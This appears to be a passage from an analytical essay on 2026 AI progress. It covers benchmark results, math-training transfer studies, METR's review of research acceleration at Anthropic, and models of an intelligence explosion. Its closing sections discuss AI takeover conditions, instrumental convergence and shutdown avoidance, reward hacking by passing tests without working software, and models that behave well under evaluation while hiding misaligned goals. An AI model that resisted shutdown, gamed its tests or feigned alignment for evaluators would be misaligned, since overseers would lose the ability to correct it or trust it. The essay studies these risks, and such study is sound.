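More direct evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes it as a challenge to adapt to new interactive environments. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) explains that these have no stated rules or goal, so an AI agent has to explore to find out what it is supposed to do. At the launch, the foundation reported that people could solve every environment and that the best models scored under 1 per cent.

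Six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 per cent in November, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Both scores are for the standard harness, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers. With a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent.

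Most of the rise since March happened without OpenAI's harness, so the title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is overstated. Still, the difference of 30 to 37 points shows how much a model's performance depends on the software around it. A company that uses the same model in its own clumsy system may get much worse results.

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, was impressed by the result. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) denied that it proved general intelligence and expected many failures on open-ended tasks in the real world. The design of the test supports this caution. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't involve theorems, but a computer scores it, and a developer can have a model play similar games any number of times. A high score also doesn't require a frontier model. Faisal reports that an open-source entry that can run offline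 won this year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is broader, combining scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, five points above GPT-6 Astra. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gain of five points in roughly two months was about twice the usual pace. This suggests that progress extends well beyond mathematics. But as Patel remarked to Sanderson, a benchmark and a training environment are essentially the same thing, since both need an answer that someone can score. An index made of benchmarks therefore leaves out the work that is hardest to train for, and probably overstates progress across work as a whole.

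AI's mathematical skill has also had practical results in cryptography. Widely used American standards for elliptic-curve cryptography, a method of securing and signing data, depend on "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency supplied without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000. Some people suspected a backdoor. Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) that an internal Claude model had found the source of the seeds in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock, which makes a backdoor much less plausible. People had been looking for a joke phrase, which an agency employee recalled as the source. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result.

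A few weeks later, Google DeepMind announced that its agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in RSA, an older encryption method, when used with outdated 1024-bit keys. One gets around old protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns breaking such keys in bulk, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). These discoveries matter more to the public than most theorems, but cryptography is close to mathematics and nearly as easy to check. Anyone with the right generator and starting time can run it and check whether it produces the seeds.

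### Training on mathematics, testing on something else

Frontier labs train their models on many subjects, so a model that is good at both proofs and programming may simply have been trained on both. To isolate the effect of mathematics, researchers take a smaller open model, train it on mathematics alone, and test it on other tasks before and after.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 existing models and found that many of those that were good at mathematics had not improved elsewhere. They then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned by reinforcement, with a reward for correct answers, and another learned by imitating a stronger model's worked solutions. The average mathematics score rose from 27.7 to 53.8 with reinforcement and to 49.8 with imitation.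 On four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation, the average rose from 45.7 to 53.2 with reinforcement but fell to 21.1 with imitation.

Reinforcement also helped on four other reasoning tests, in science, coding, planning and medicine, raising the average score from 30.2 to 51.0 (the paper prints 60.0, which doesn't match its own figures). About two thirds of the gain came from the planning test, where the untrained model scored only 10.7. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the same untrained model at 54.3 on that test. The lower figure probably reflects how Huan and colleagues put the questions or read the answers, and much of the apparent improvement in planning may therefore not be real. Without the planning test, the average still rose from 36.6 to 46.2.

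Cheng, Huang and colleagues also found that transfer depends on the model. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Qwen improved at coding (from 29.4 to 35.3) and planning (54.3 to 66.1) but got worse at using software tools (30.9 to 22.7). Gemma got better at using tools (43.3 to 52.6) and worse at planning (69.3 to 65.0), and its score on the same coding test barely changed. Both models got worse at refusing harmful requests.

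They attribute this to the strategies a model uses. After training, Qwen used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question, down from 3.24, because reinforcement favours those that work on mathematics. Performance on another task improves if the task calls for those strategies, and declines if it needs one that the training has suppressed.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the clearest comparison in *When Domains Interact*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 5,000 problems from one field at a time. The table shows the model's gains in percentage points.

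| Test | After training on mathematics | After training on the tested field |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +25.7 |
| Science | +9.0 | +27.3 |
| Logic | +9.0 | +76.6 |
| Puzzles | +3.8 | +26.7 |

Training on mathematics produced a third of the available gain in science and less than 15 per cent of it in logic and puzzles. Transfer in the other direction was much stronger. Training on logic alone raised the mathematics score by 24.2 points, almost as much as training on mathematics did. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned a lot of mathematics from its original training text, and that practice at almost any kind of reasoning therefore helped it use that knowledge.

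Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found a similar pattern across six fields. Mathematics, coding and science improved after training in other fields, whereas logic, reading tables and predicting a program's output needed training of their own. If mathematics is this easy to improve, a jump in mathematical ability is a poor guide to a model's progress at anything else.

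Skills might transfer more dependably in larger models. *ROSS* (2026) gave further mathematical training to a model with 35 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and the model's scores rose on every coding and instruction-following test in the comparison. But answers in coding, as in mathematics, can be checked, and none of these studies tested months-long projects or judgements about policy.

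Frontier labs can train a model directly on any work they find a way to score, so AI could become good at one field after another even if practice at mathematics improved nothing else. How many fields this reaches depends on how much of the world's work developers can turn into tasks that a model can repeat and a computer can grade, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is little help in estimating that.

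## Could the same methods automate AI research?

AI research matters more to the argument about superintelligence than any other work developers might learn to score. A model that was good only at improving models could still help build a successor that was good at law, biology and engineering. The argument can therefore hold even if skill at mathematics doesn't carry over directly to those fields, as long as the methods that produced that skill also work for AI research.

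Researchers at frontier labs now use existing models to write code, run experiments and analyse results, and they use what they learn to train the next model, which then helps them more. This is more ordinary than the program rewriting its own code that "recursive self-improvement" may suggest. For now, people choose what to work on and judge the results. Premises 2 and 3 require that AI take over those jobs too, and that progress then speed up and not stall.

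### Patel's argument from mathematics

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The mathematical results of the following months did much to change that view, and Patel explained why in the November essay that also responded to Ord.

AI research has targets a computer can check. One is a model's error in predicting text it hasn't seen. OpenAI's chief scientist linked a fall in this error to the company's mathematical results. To test a new design, a researcher can train one small model with it and one without it, then compare their errors, without anyone having to judge whether the idea is elegant.

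Next, Patel argues that AI research depends less than mathematics on developing new concepts, which is the ability AI lacks. Mathematicians want understanding, so they value a new concept such as group theory more than a long list of settled conjectures. AI labs want whatever makes training cheaper or models smarter, even if no one can explain why it works. According to Patel, the progress of the past decade and a half needed little new theory, so working through thousands of minor ideas would be enormously valuable in AI research, though much less so in mathematics.

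Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. By then, many researchers had identified attention, a mechanism that lets a model relate distant parts of a text, as a way to train in parallel and handle longer sequences. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have combined the existing pieces two years earlier. In mathematics, AI has been best at persisting and combining known ideas. But the transformer looks easier to invent in hindsight because we now know which pieces to combine. An AI system wouldn't need to know this if it tried thousands of combinations, but it would need enough compute to test them.

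The last step in the argument is that automating AI research would lead to AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. As Patel said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), GPT-6 can solve a Millennium problem but can't replace a video editor. It still does almost everything better than GPT-3 did. That improvement took about six years, and Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in one.

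### Who defines the target?

Cindy Wu objected on X that Patel had skipped the hardest step, because "climbing a metric involves defining it". A model trained on a flawed target learns to exploit the flaw. Wu argued that most of the work of building general AI consists of turning fuzzy concepts into targets that a model can pursue without gaming them, and that this takes carefully made data and training environments. On this view, saying that AI will automate the data assumes that this problem has already been solved.

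Patel replied that good general targets already exist, such as a model's error on unseen text, how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and how soon it could work out general relativity if it had read nothing written after 1700. Patel added that a better learning method tends to help everywhere. For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also turned out to be good at writing text and generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems.

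Patel cited a study done with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared text collections and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and found better ways to generate artificial text. People who know only machine learning can do both, so an AI system doing research presumably could too.

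This answers Wu for pre-training but works much less well for later stages, when developers teach a model to carry out tasks. A low prediction error doesn't show whether a model gives sound medical advice or hides its mistakes. Some of Patel's other targets are also expensive to use. Each attempt at the general-relativity test, for example, needs a new model trained only on old text, so nobody could run it a thousand times a day. Patel's examples of general methods are better evidence, because in each case researchers used a narrow target and got a broad improvement.

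### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. METR took no payment for the work. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

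The published part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR plotted each model's score against time and found that the slope was 1.9 times as steep after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If that is right, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously had in two.

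The interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. When METR changed its assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from other developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later pace look faster than it was. The METR team was not unanimous, and said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

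METR also had to work out how much of the acceleration AI had caused. In May, Todd had considered several explanations for a recent jump in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, including a larger model and a general improvement in the skills that agents need. He doubted that AI-assisted research was the cause. METR had data that outsiders lacked, and it confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

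Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic's own public statements had been more modest, even though a company preparing to sell shares to the public might want to look fast. In an August report, it said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated from the private version of that report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

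The finding also went against some experts' expectations. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The public evidence supports a real acceleration on tasks that a computer or a model can grade, but whether it extends to messier work is unknown. Accepting the 80 per cent figure also requires trusting METR's judgement.

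### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains than METR did. In informal emoji polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa points out that personal productivity differs from the pace of model development, since an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment, shows how the two figures could both be roughly right.

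Models improve because labs use more compute for training and because researchers find better methods. If each used to supply half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra assumes that methods must improve two to three times as fast.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a standard economic formula in which the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so two to three times the output takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra arrives at an estimate of roughly ten times the labour, and stresses that it is very uncertain.

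This result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally. If labour mattered more, a smaller gain would be enough. The agreement with the polls is mildly encouraging, but an average of emoji votes is weak evidence.

### What the labs count

Anthropic has also estimated that the share of its research led by Claude rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, as Patel notes. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, and people still supervised the work. If AI had finished that 26 per cent instantly and given no help with the rest, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Most of any tenfold gain in labour must therefore come from AI's help with work that people still lead.

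OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

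In November OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the kind of work, with rates of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The lower figure fits poorly with Patel's argument. Engineers can measure whether such code returns the right output and how fast it runs, so the low success rate can't be due only to a lack of checkable targets.

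These percentages cover only the tasks researchers chose to give to agents. If researchers hold back work they expect agents to fail at, 46 per cent overstates the share of all research that AI could do. But the rise since March may understate how much agents have improved, because people tend to give agents harder tasks as they come to trust them.

### Can AI choose the right experiments?

An experiment is useful only if it was well chosen, and researchers call the judgement this takes "research taste". Ord's account of mathematics would suggest that this is the hardest part of research for AI. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides research taste into choosing interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Its benchmark sets the problem, so it tests only design and interpretation.

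TasteVal has eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training text and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test describes the experiments to run, and a separate coding agent writes and runs the code. Every run uses the same coding agent so that programming skill doesn't affect the result. Each run can use a single H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the tasks with the same coding agent and limits. The best human attempt at each task served as the standard.

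The main measure compares how much compute a model and an expert need to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per run. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better than the best expert attempt, though by an uncertain margin. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before then.

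A different measure from the same runs shows no acceleration. Comparing only final scores, regardless of the compute used, the best models' performance relative to the experts has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The two findings are compatible because scores often rise slowly late in a run, so even a small lead in score can correspond to a large saving in compute. The saving matters more for the feedback loop, because a lab whose AI needs half as much compute per discovery can make more discoveries with the chips it has.

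Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that the tasks are easy to verify and give quick feedback, and one chip for 40 hours is very little computing power by a frontier lab's standards. The benchmark also gives Wu's objection some support. Each task took about 30 hours to design and build, and people and AI systems then tried to find ways to cheat. An auditor found no cheating in the newest models' final submissions. AI may therefore be very good at pursuing a research target once people have made it hard to game.

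### The feedback model

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Smith (2026) summarises the idea in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*: the smarter AI gets, the faster it can make itself smarter. But each improvement may also be harder to find than the last, so an explosion isn't guaranteed. Modern growth models compare the two effects.

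Software quality here means how much a lab can do with a fixed amount of compute, and r is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles. If r is 1.5, doubling cumulative effort raises software quality by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8.

Suppose AI now does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time software quality doubles, the same chips do twice as much research per month. But the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one did. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, which is 2^(1/r − 1). If the first doubling takes six months, the model gives these results:

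| r | Each doubling takes | First four doublings, in months | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long as the last | 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.0 | 26 months |
| 1 | as long as the last | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6 | 27 years |

When r is 1.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would take only about 29 months (6 ÷ 0.206). That can't happen, because there must be some limit to what software can get out of a chip. The model predicts only that progress accelerates until something outside the model limits it. When r is 0.7, AI research continues without people but keeps slowing down, so full automation alone is not enough for an explosion.

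In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought estimate that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. At 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, and all the doublings together take about 55 months. The range includes values at which progress would speed up and values at which it would slow down, so the estimates don't settle whether there would be an explosion.

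METR's finding doesn't settle the question either, because people still do much of the research at Anthropic and the lab keeps adding compute. r describes what happens when AI does all the research with a fixed supply of chips.

### Compute, experiments and experience

The calculation above assumes that doubling AI labour doubles research output. If experiments matter as much as labour, as in Cotra's formula, and the compute for them stays fixed, doubling the labour multiplies research output by only about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. When r is 1.5, each doubling takes 1.12 times as long, so the growth that looked explosive slows down, and an explosion would require r to be above 2.

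But better training methods let a lab run the same experiment with less compute, and better research taste gets more out of each experiment. If these savings grow as fast as software quality does, experiments stop being a separate limit. The trend in TasteVal suggests that taste, at least, is improving quickly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details.

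John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, described another kind of bottleneck in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). A new model amazes people, but after a month or so they discover where its judgement is weak or where it can't check its own work. Those weaknesses limit the whole project, so a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher a hundred times as productive. Schulman thought this cycle might repeat more often than people expect. In the same discussion, Beren Millidge of Zyphra, a company developing open-source models, raised the possibility that AI will excel at everything people turn into a benchmark and still fall short in the real world, but considered this unlikely.

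In Ord's view, current models may manage hill climbing, in which a researcher makes many small changes and keeps those that help, but they have not yet shown that they can produce rare creative ideas such as connectionism, the approach of building intelligence from networks of simple units. Ord told Wiblin in July that if AI can advance through small changes alone, growth could be explosive. Patel answers that the field has needed little new theory so far. That is a fair description of the past, but the field could still need a few ideas as important as connectionism, and nobody can tell in advance whether it will.

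Ord also doubts that an AI could learn everything a superintelligence would need inside a data centre. An AI trained there might resemble the most brilliant 21-year-old ever and still be a poor choice to run Apple, because that job takes years of watching business cycles and earning people's trust. Ord guessed that reaching senior-level skill might take another six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Many copies could pool what they learn, but they would still have to wait for events to happen. If Ord is right, automated research could produce exceptional AI scientists well before it produced superintelligence.

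### When might it happen?

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, disagree mainly about how likely AI is to enter a feedback loop of improving itself. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that within three years AI would improve itself enough to make perhaps ten years of progress in six months, with roughly fixed compute and data. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to support a higher estimate. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent and expected AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear quickly once research was fully automated.

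Other forecasters use different milestones, which makes their dates hard to compare. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave the most alarming forecast in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz thought superintelligence in 2027 had more than a negligible chance, but warned against treating it as the baseline.

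| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, if nobody slows down |
| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | AI that can take over AI research | Under 50% in 2027; surprising if not close by the end of 2028 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
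| Ord | AI able to take over the world and double the pace of science | Median 2038 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Ord's forecast dates from July, before the Navier–Stokes proof and METR's assessment, and even then Ord couldn't rule out an arrival within nine months. Erdil, whose median is 2040, still gives a chance of up to one in five that an intelligence explosion happens before 2029. Someone could share either forecaster's view and still regard the next few years as dangerous.

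The dates also depend heavily on short runs of data. Jaffe and Sherburn took their three-month doubling time, based on less than a year of results on eight tasks, and put it into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting tool from Kokotajlo's group. The model's median date for superintelligence moved about 19 months earlier, from mid-2030 to late 2028, and its estimate of the chance that better research taste alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 per cent.

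## Would people lose control of AI that outthinks them?

Even if the earliest of these forecasts is right, premise 4 needs a separate argument, because people often stay in charge of others who know far more than they do. A patient can't follow a surgeon's reasoning, but the surgeon usually wants the patient to recover, can operate only where a hospital allows it, and can lose the licence to practise.

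For AI systems to seize control, four conditions would have to hold together:

1. The systems have the ability to outmanoeuvre organised human opposition.
2. Their goals conflict with what people want.
3. They have access to the world, through computers, money, machines or people willing to act for them.
4. People's attempts to correct them or switch them off fail.

In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) similarly separates power from motive. Someone can accept that AI agents might become powerful enough to disempower humanity and still ask how hard it would be to make sure they never do.

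In the post, Wang goes straight from ability to loss of control. Wang doubted that people could control unconstrained self-improvement and, as Giella reports, found it "equally hard" to imagine them controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. The closest Wang comes to linking ability with loss of control is the remark, quoted by Lichtenberg, that the Riemann proof came from work with "an alien mind that we don't understand". If nobody understands how a system thinks, we can't be sure what it will pursue. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't settle whether the system's goals conflict with ours.

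Wang also called building an atomic bomb "a homework problem" compared with the Riemann hypothesis. If so, the difficulty of what AI can do is a poor measure of how dangerous it is, since building a weapon was easier than proving a conjecture about prime numbers.

### From theorem prover to agent

A pure theorem prover receives a mathematical statement, returns a proof in Lean and stops. A developer can turn the same trained model into a general agent by adding software for using tools, permission to act and, usually, more training on long tasks.

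| Condition | Theorem prover | General agent built on the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Superhuman in one field | May also program, plan, persuade and hack |
| Conflicting goals | Little scope, since the task ends when Lean accepts the proof | More scope, since it works towards open-ended aims for days or weeks |
| Access | Sends text to a proof checker | Runs code, sends messages, spends money |
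| Failure of correction | Unlikely, since people can ignore it or switch it off | Possible, if it has copied itself or people have come to depend on it |

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents fell somewhere in between, since they could run code but had only a stored copy of the internet. If OpenAI had connected them to the live internet, given them cloud accounts and told them to raise the company's revenue, they would have been no better at mathematics, but far more could have gone wrong. A proof is evidence only of mathematical ability, not of what a system can access or what it has been told to do.

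Mathematical skill can help an agent gain access, though, because an agent that can break encryption doesn't need anyone to give it a password. Google DeepMind's agents found weaknesses in outdated RSA keys.

Experts disagree about how far the other abilities will go. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that nothing makes AI stop at the human level. Their example is the board game Go, in which AI took about a year to get from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Their group includes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who think that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone.

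In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Forecasting and persuasion are among the abilities that would matter most for taking power. Extra intelligence helps less in forecasting an election than in Go, where the rules are fixed and both players see the whole board, because an election can turn on a scandal that nobody could have foreseen. This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence could plan a takeover years ahead. It is less reassuring about hacking, where an attacker learns at once whether an attempt has worked and can try again, much as in mathematics.

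### Where conflicting goals could come from

In January 2025 the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky. Gowers mainly argued that an AI couldn't want to kill anyone unless it had wants, and that it wasn't clear AI had any. In his essay of 16 October, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he classes his arguments from that time as "layer-1", meaning that they occur to people when they first consider the issue and already have well-known answers. The usual answer to his main argument is that an AI doesn't need feelings to pursue a goal. A Go program presumably feels nothing about winning, but it chooses moves that lead to a win and blocks whatever its opponent tries. An agent that steers towards an outcome just as reliably could resist people in the same way.

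The case for conflict starts with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. For example, a developer who can train a model to find correct proofs could instead reward it for wrong proofs that fool the reader, which would take at least as much intelligence. Bostrom's claim undermines the hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out what is good and then do it. But it shows only that bad goals are possible, not how likely they are.

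The next step is instrumental convergence, which means that resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set it out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed it. An agent whose only goal is to prove as many theorems as possible will prove fewer if someone switches it off or changes its goal, and more if it obtains more chips. It therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off, protect its goal and acquire chips, even though nobody asked it to and it has no ill will toward anyone.

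Goals that look compatible can still lead to conflict. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if each always does whatever best serves their own goal, each has a reason to control every resource. The piece treats this maximising as only one kind of goal-directedness. A person who wants a tidy house usually stops cleaning when the house is tidy, and an AI system might also stop once it has met its goal.

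Alexander Turner and colleagues gave instrumental convergence a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). As a simple example, suppose switching an agent off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on lets it bring about any one of nine others. If a goal is a ranking of the ten outcomes and all rankings are equally likely, the switched-off outcome comes first in a tenth of them, so 90 per cent of possible goals give the agent a reason to stay on. With 999 other outcomes, 99.9 per cent do. Turner and colleagues proved similar results for agents that act step by step in environments with certain symmetries.

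The result depends on strong assumptions, namely that the agent chooses perfectly and sees everything relevant, and that all goals count equally. Developers don't pick goals at random, and they train models to stop when asked. If that training succeeded 95 times in 100, it would hardly matter that most conceivable goals favour staying on. In a 2022 paper, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption of perfect choice and showed that the tendency also appears in less capable decision-makers, as long as the same system could pursue many different goals. That makes the result more relevant to real AI, but it still doesn't establish which goals training produces.

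Yudkowsky and Soares try to fill this gap in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour while training lasts. The image classifier that detected snow instead of wolves is a small example. Likewise, an agent rewarded whenever its software passes a set of tests might learn to make the tests pass by any means, and nobody would notice until it found a way to pass them without working software. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that have the taste without the energy. On this view, a superintelligence would probably end up with goals related to its training in ways nobody intended, and those goals would include no special concern for people.

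The comparison with evolution explains how goals can go wrong, but it doesn't justify much confidence that they will. Unlike evolution, developers can inspect their results and change their methods. The philosopher Maarten Boudry answers the title question of *What Does AI Want?* with "nothing much". In an earlier paper, he and Simon Friederich compared AI development to the domestication of animals, in which breeders choose the docile ones. Even a ruthlessly competitive market might then favour obedient AI, because customers want obedience. Three biologists and AI scholars have since rejected this optimism in a paper on "evolvable AI". Breeders can select only for what they can observe, and a model that merely appears obedient would sell just as well. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous.

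Erdil puts more weight on how present models behave. Patel says a crux of Erdil's discussion with Kokotajlo is how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem "pretty nice". If training produced more or less random goals, such widespread cooperation would be surprising. The good behaviour of current models is therefore evidence against the most pessimistic view of training, even though there have been serious exceptions.

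However, a capable system with bad goals would also have reason to behave well while people could still correct it. Paul Christiano, the OpenAI board member with the most alarming forecast above, made this point in a series of lectures in Toronto in November. He said that models can recognise when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they think the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If, for example, an aligned model passes a safety test 99 per cent of the time and a misaligned model that recognises the test passes 95 per cent of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that the model is aligned by only 1.04 (0.99 ÷ 0.95). Erdil's evidence is therefore much stronger for models too weak to hide their goals consistently than it will be for superintelligence.

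### Who gives AI its power?

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is that AI gets its power from the access people give it when they deploy it. By power they mean the ability to change one's surroundings, which they distinguish from intelligence. A company won't let an AI system run a factory until the system has worked reliably in less important jobs, and one that pursued its instructions in absurd or destructive ways would fail long before then. People can also limit what each system may do, monitor it and build in ways to stop it, as engineers do with other dangerous machines. Since organisations adopt new technology slowly, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to have decades to learn how to control AI in these ways.

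This argument is persuasive about hospitals and power stations, but less so about frontier labs, which are the first to use their own models and have the strongest reason to trust them with more. Agents that automate AI research would run experiments on the lab's chips, handle its code and help train their successors. They could gain access to some of the most powerful technology in the world even if no hospital or factory had adopted them. Good performance in small jobs would also reassure people only if the system behaved the same way in big ones, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would.

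The philosopher Seth Lazar, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard and Narayanan had earlier argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that people pose a greater danger than AI itself, because the greatest risks from technology have historically come from the people who control it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate risk from a takeover by AI. Solving alignment would reduce the risk of an AI takeover but could increase the risk of a human one, since a would-be dictator would benefit from AI that obeyed.

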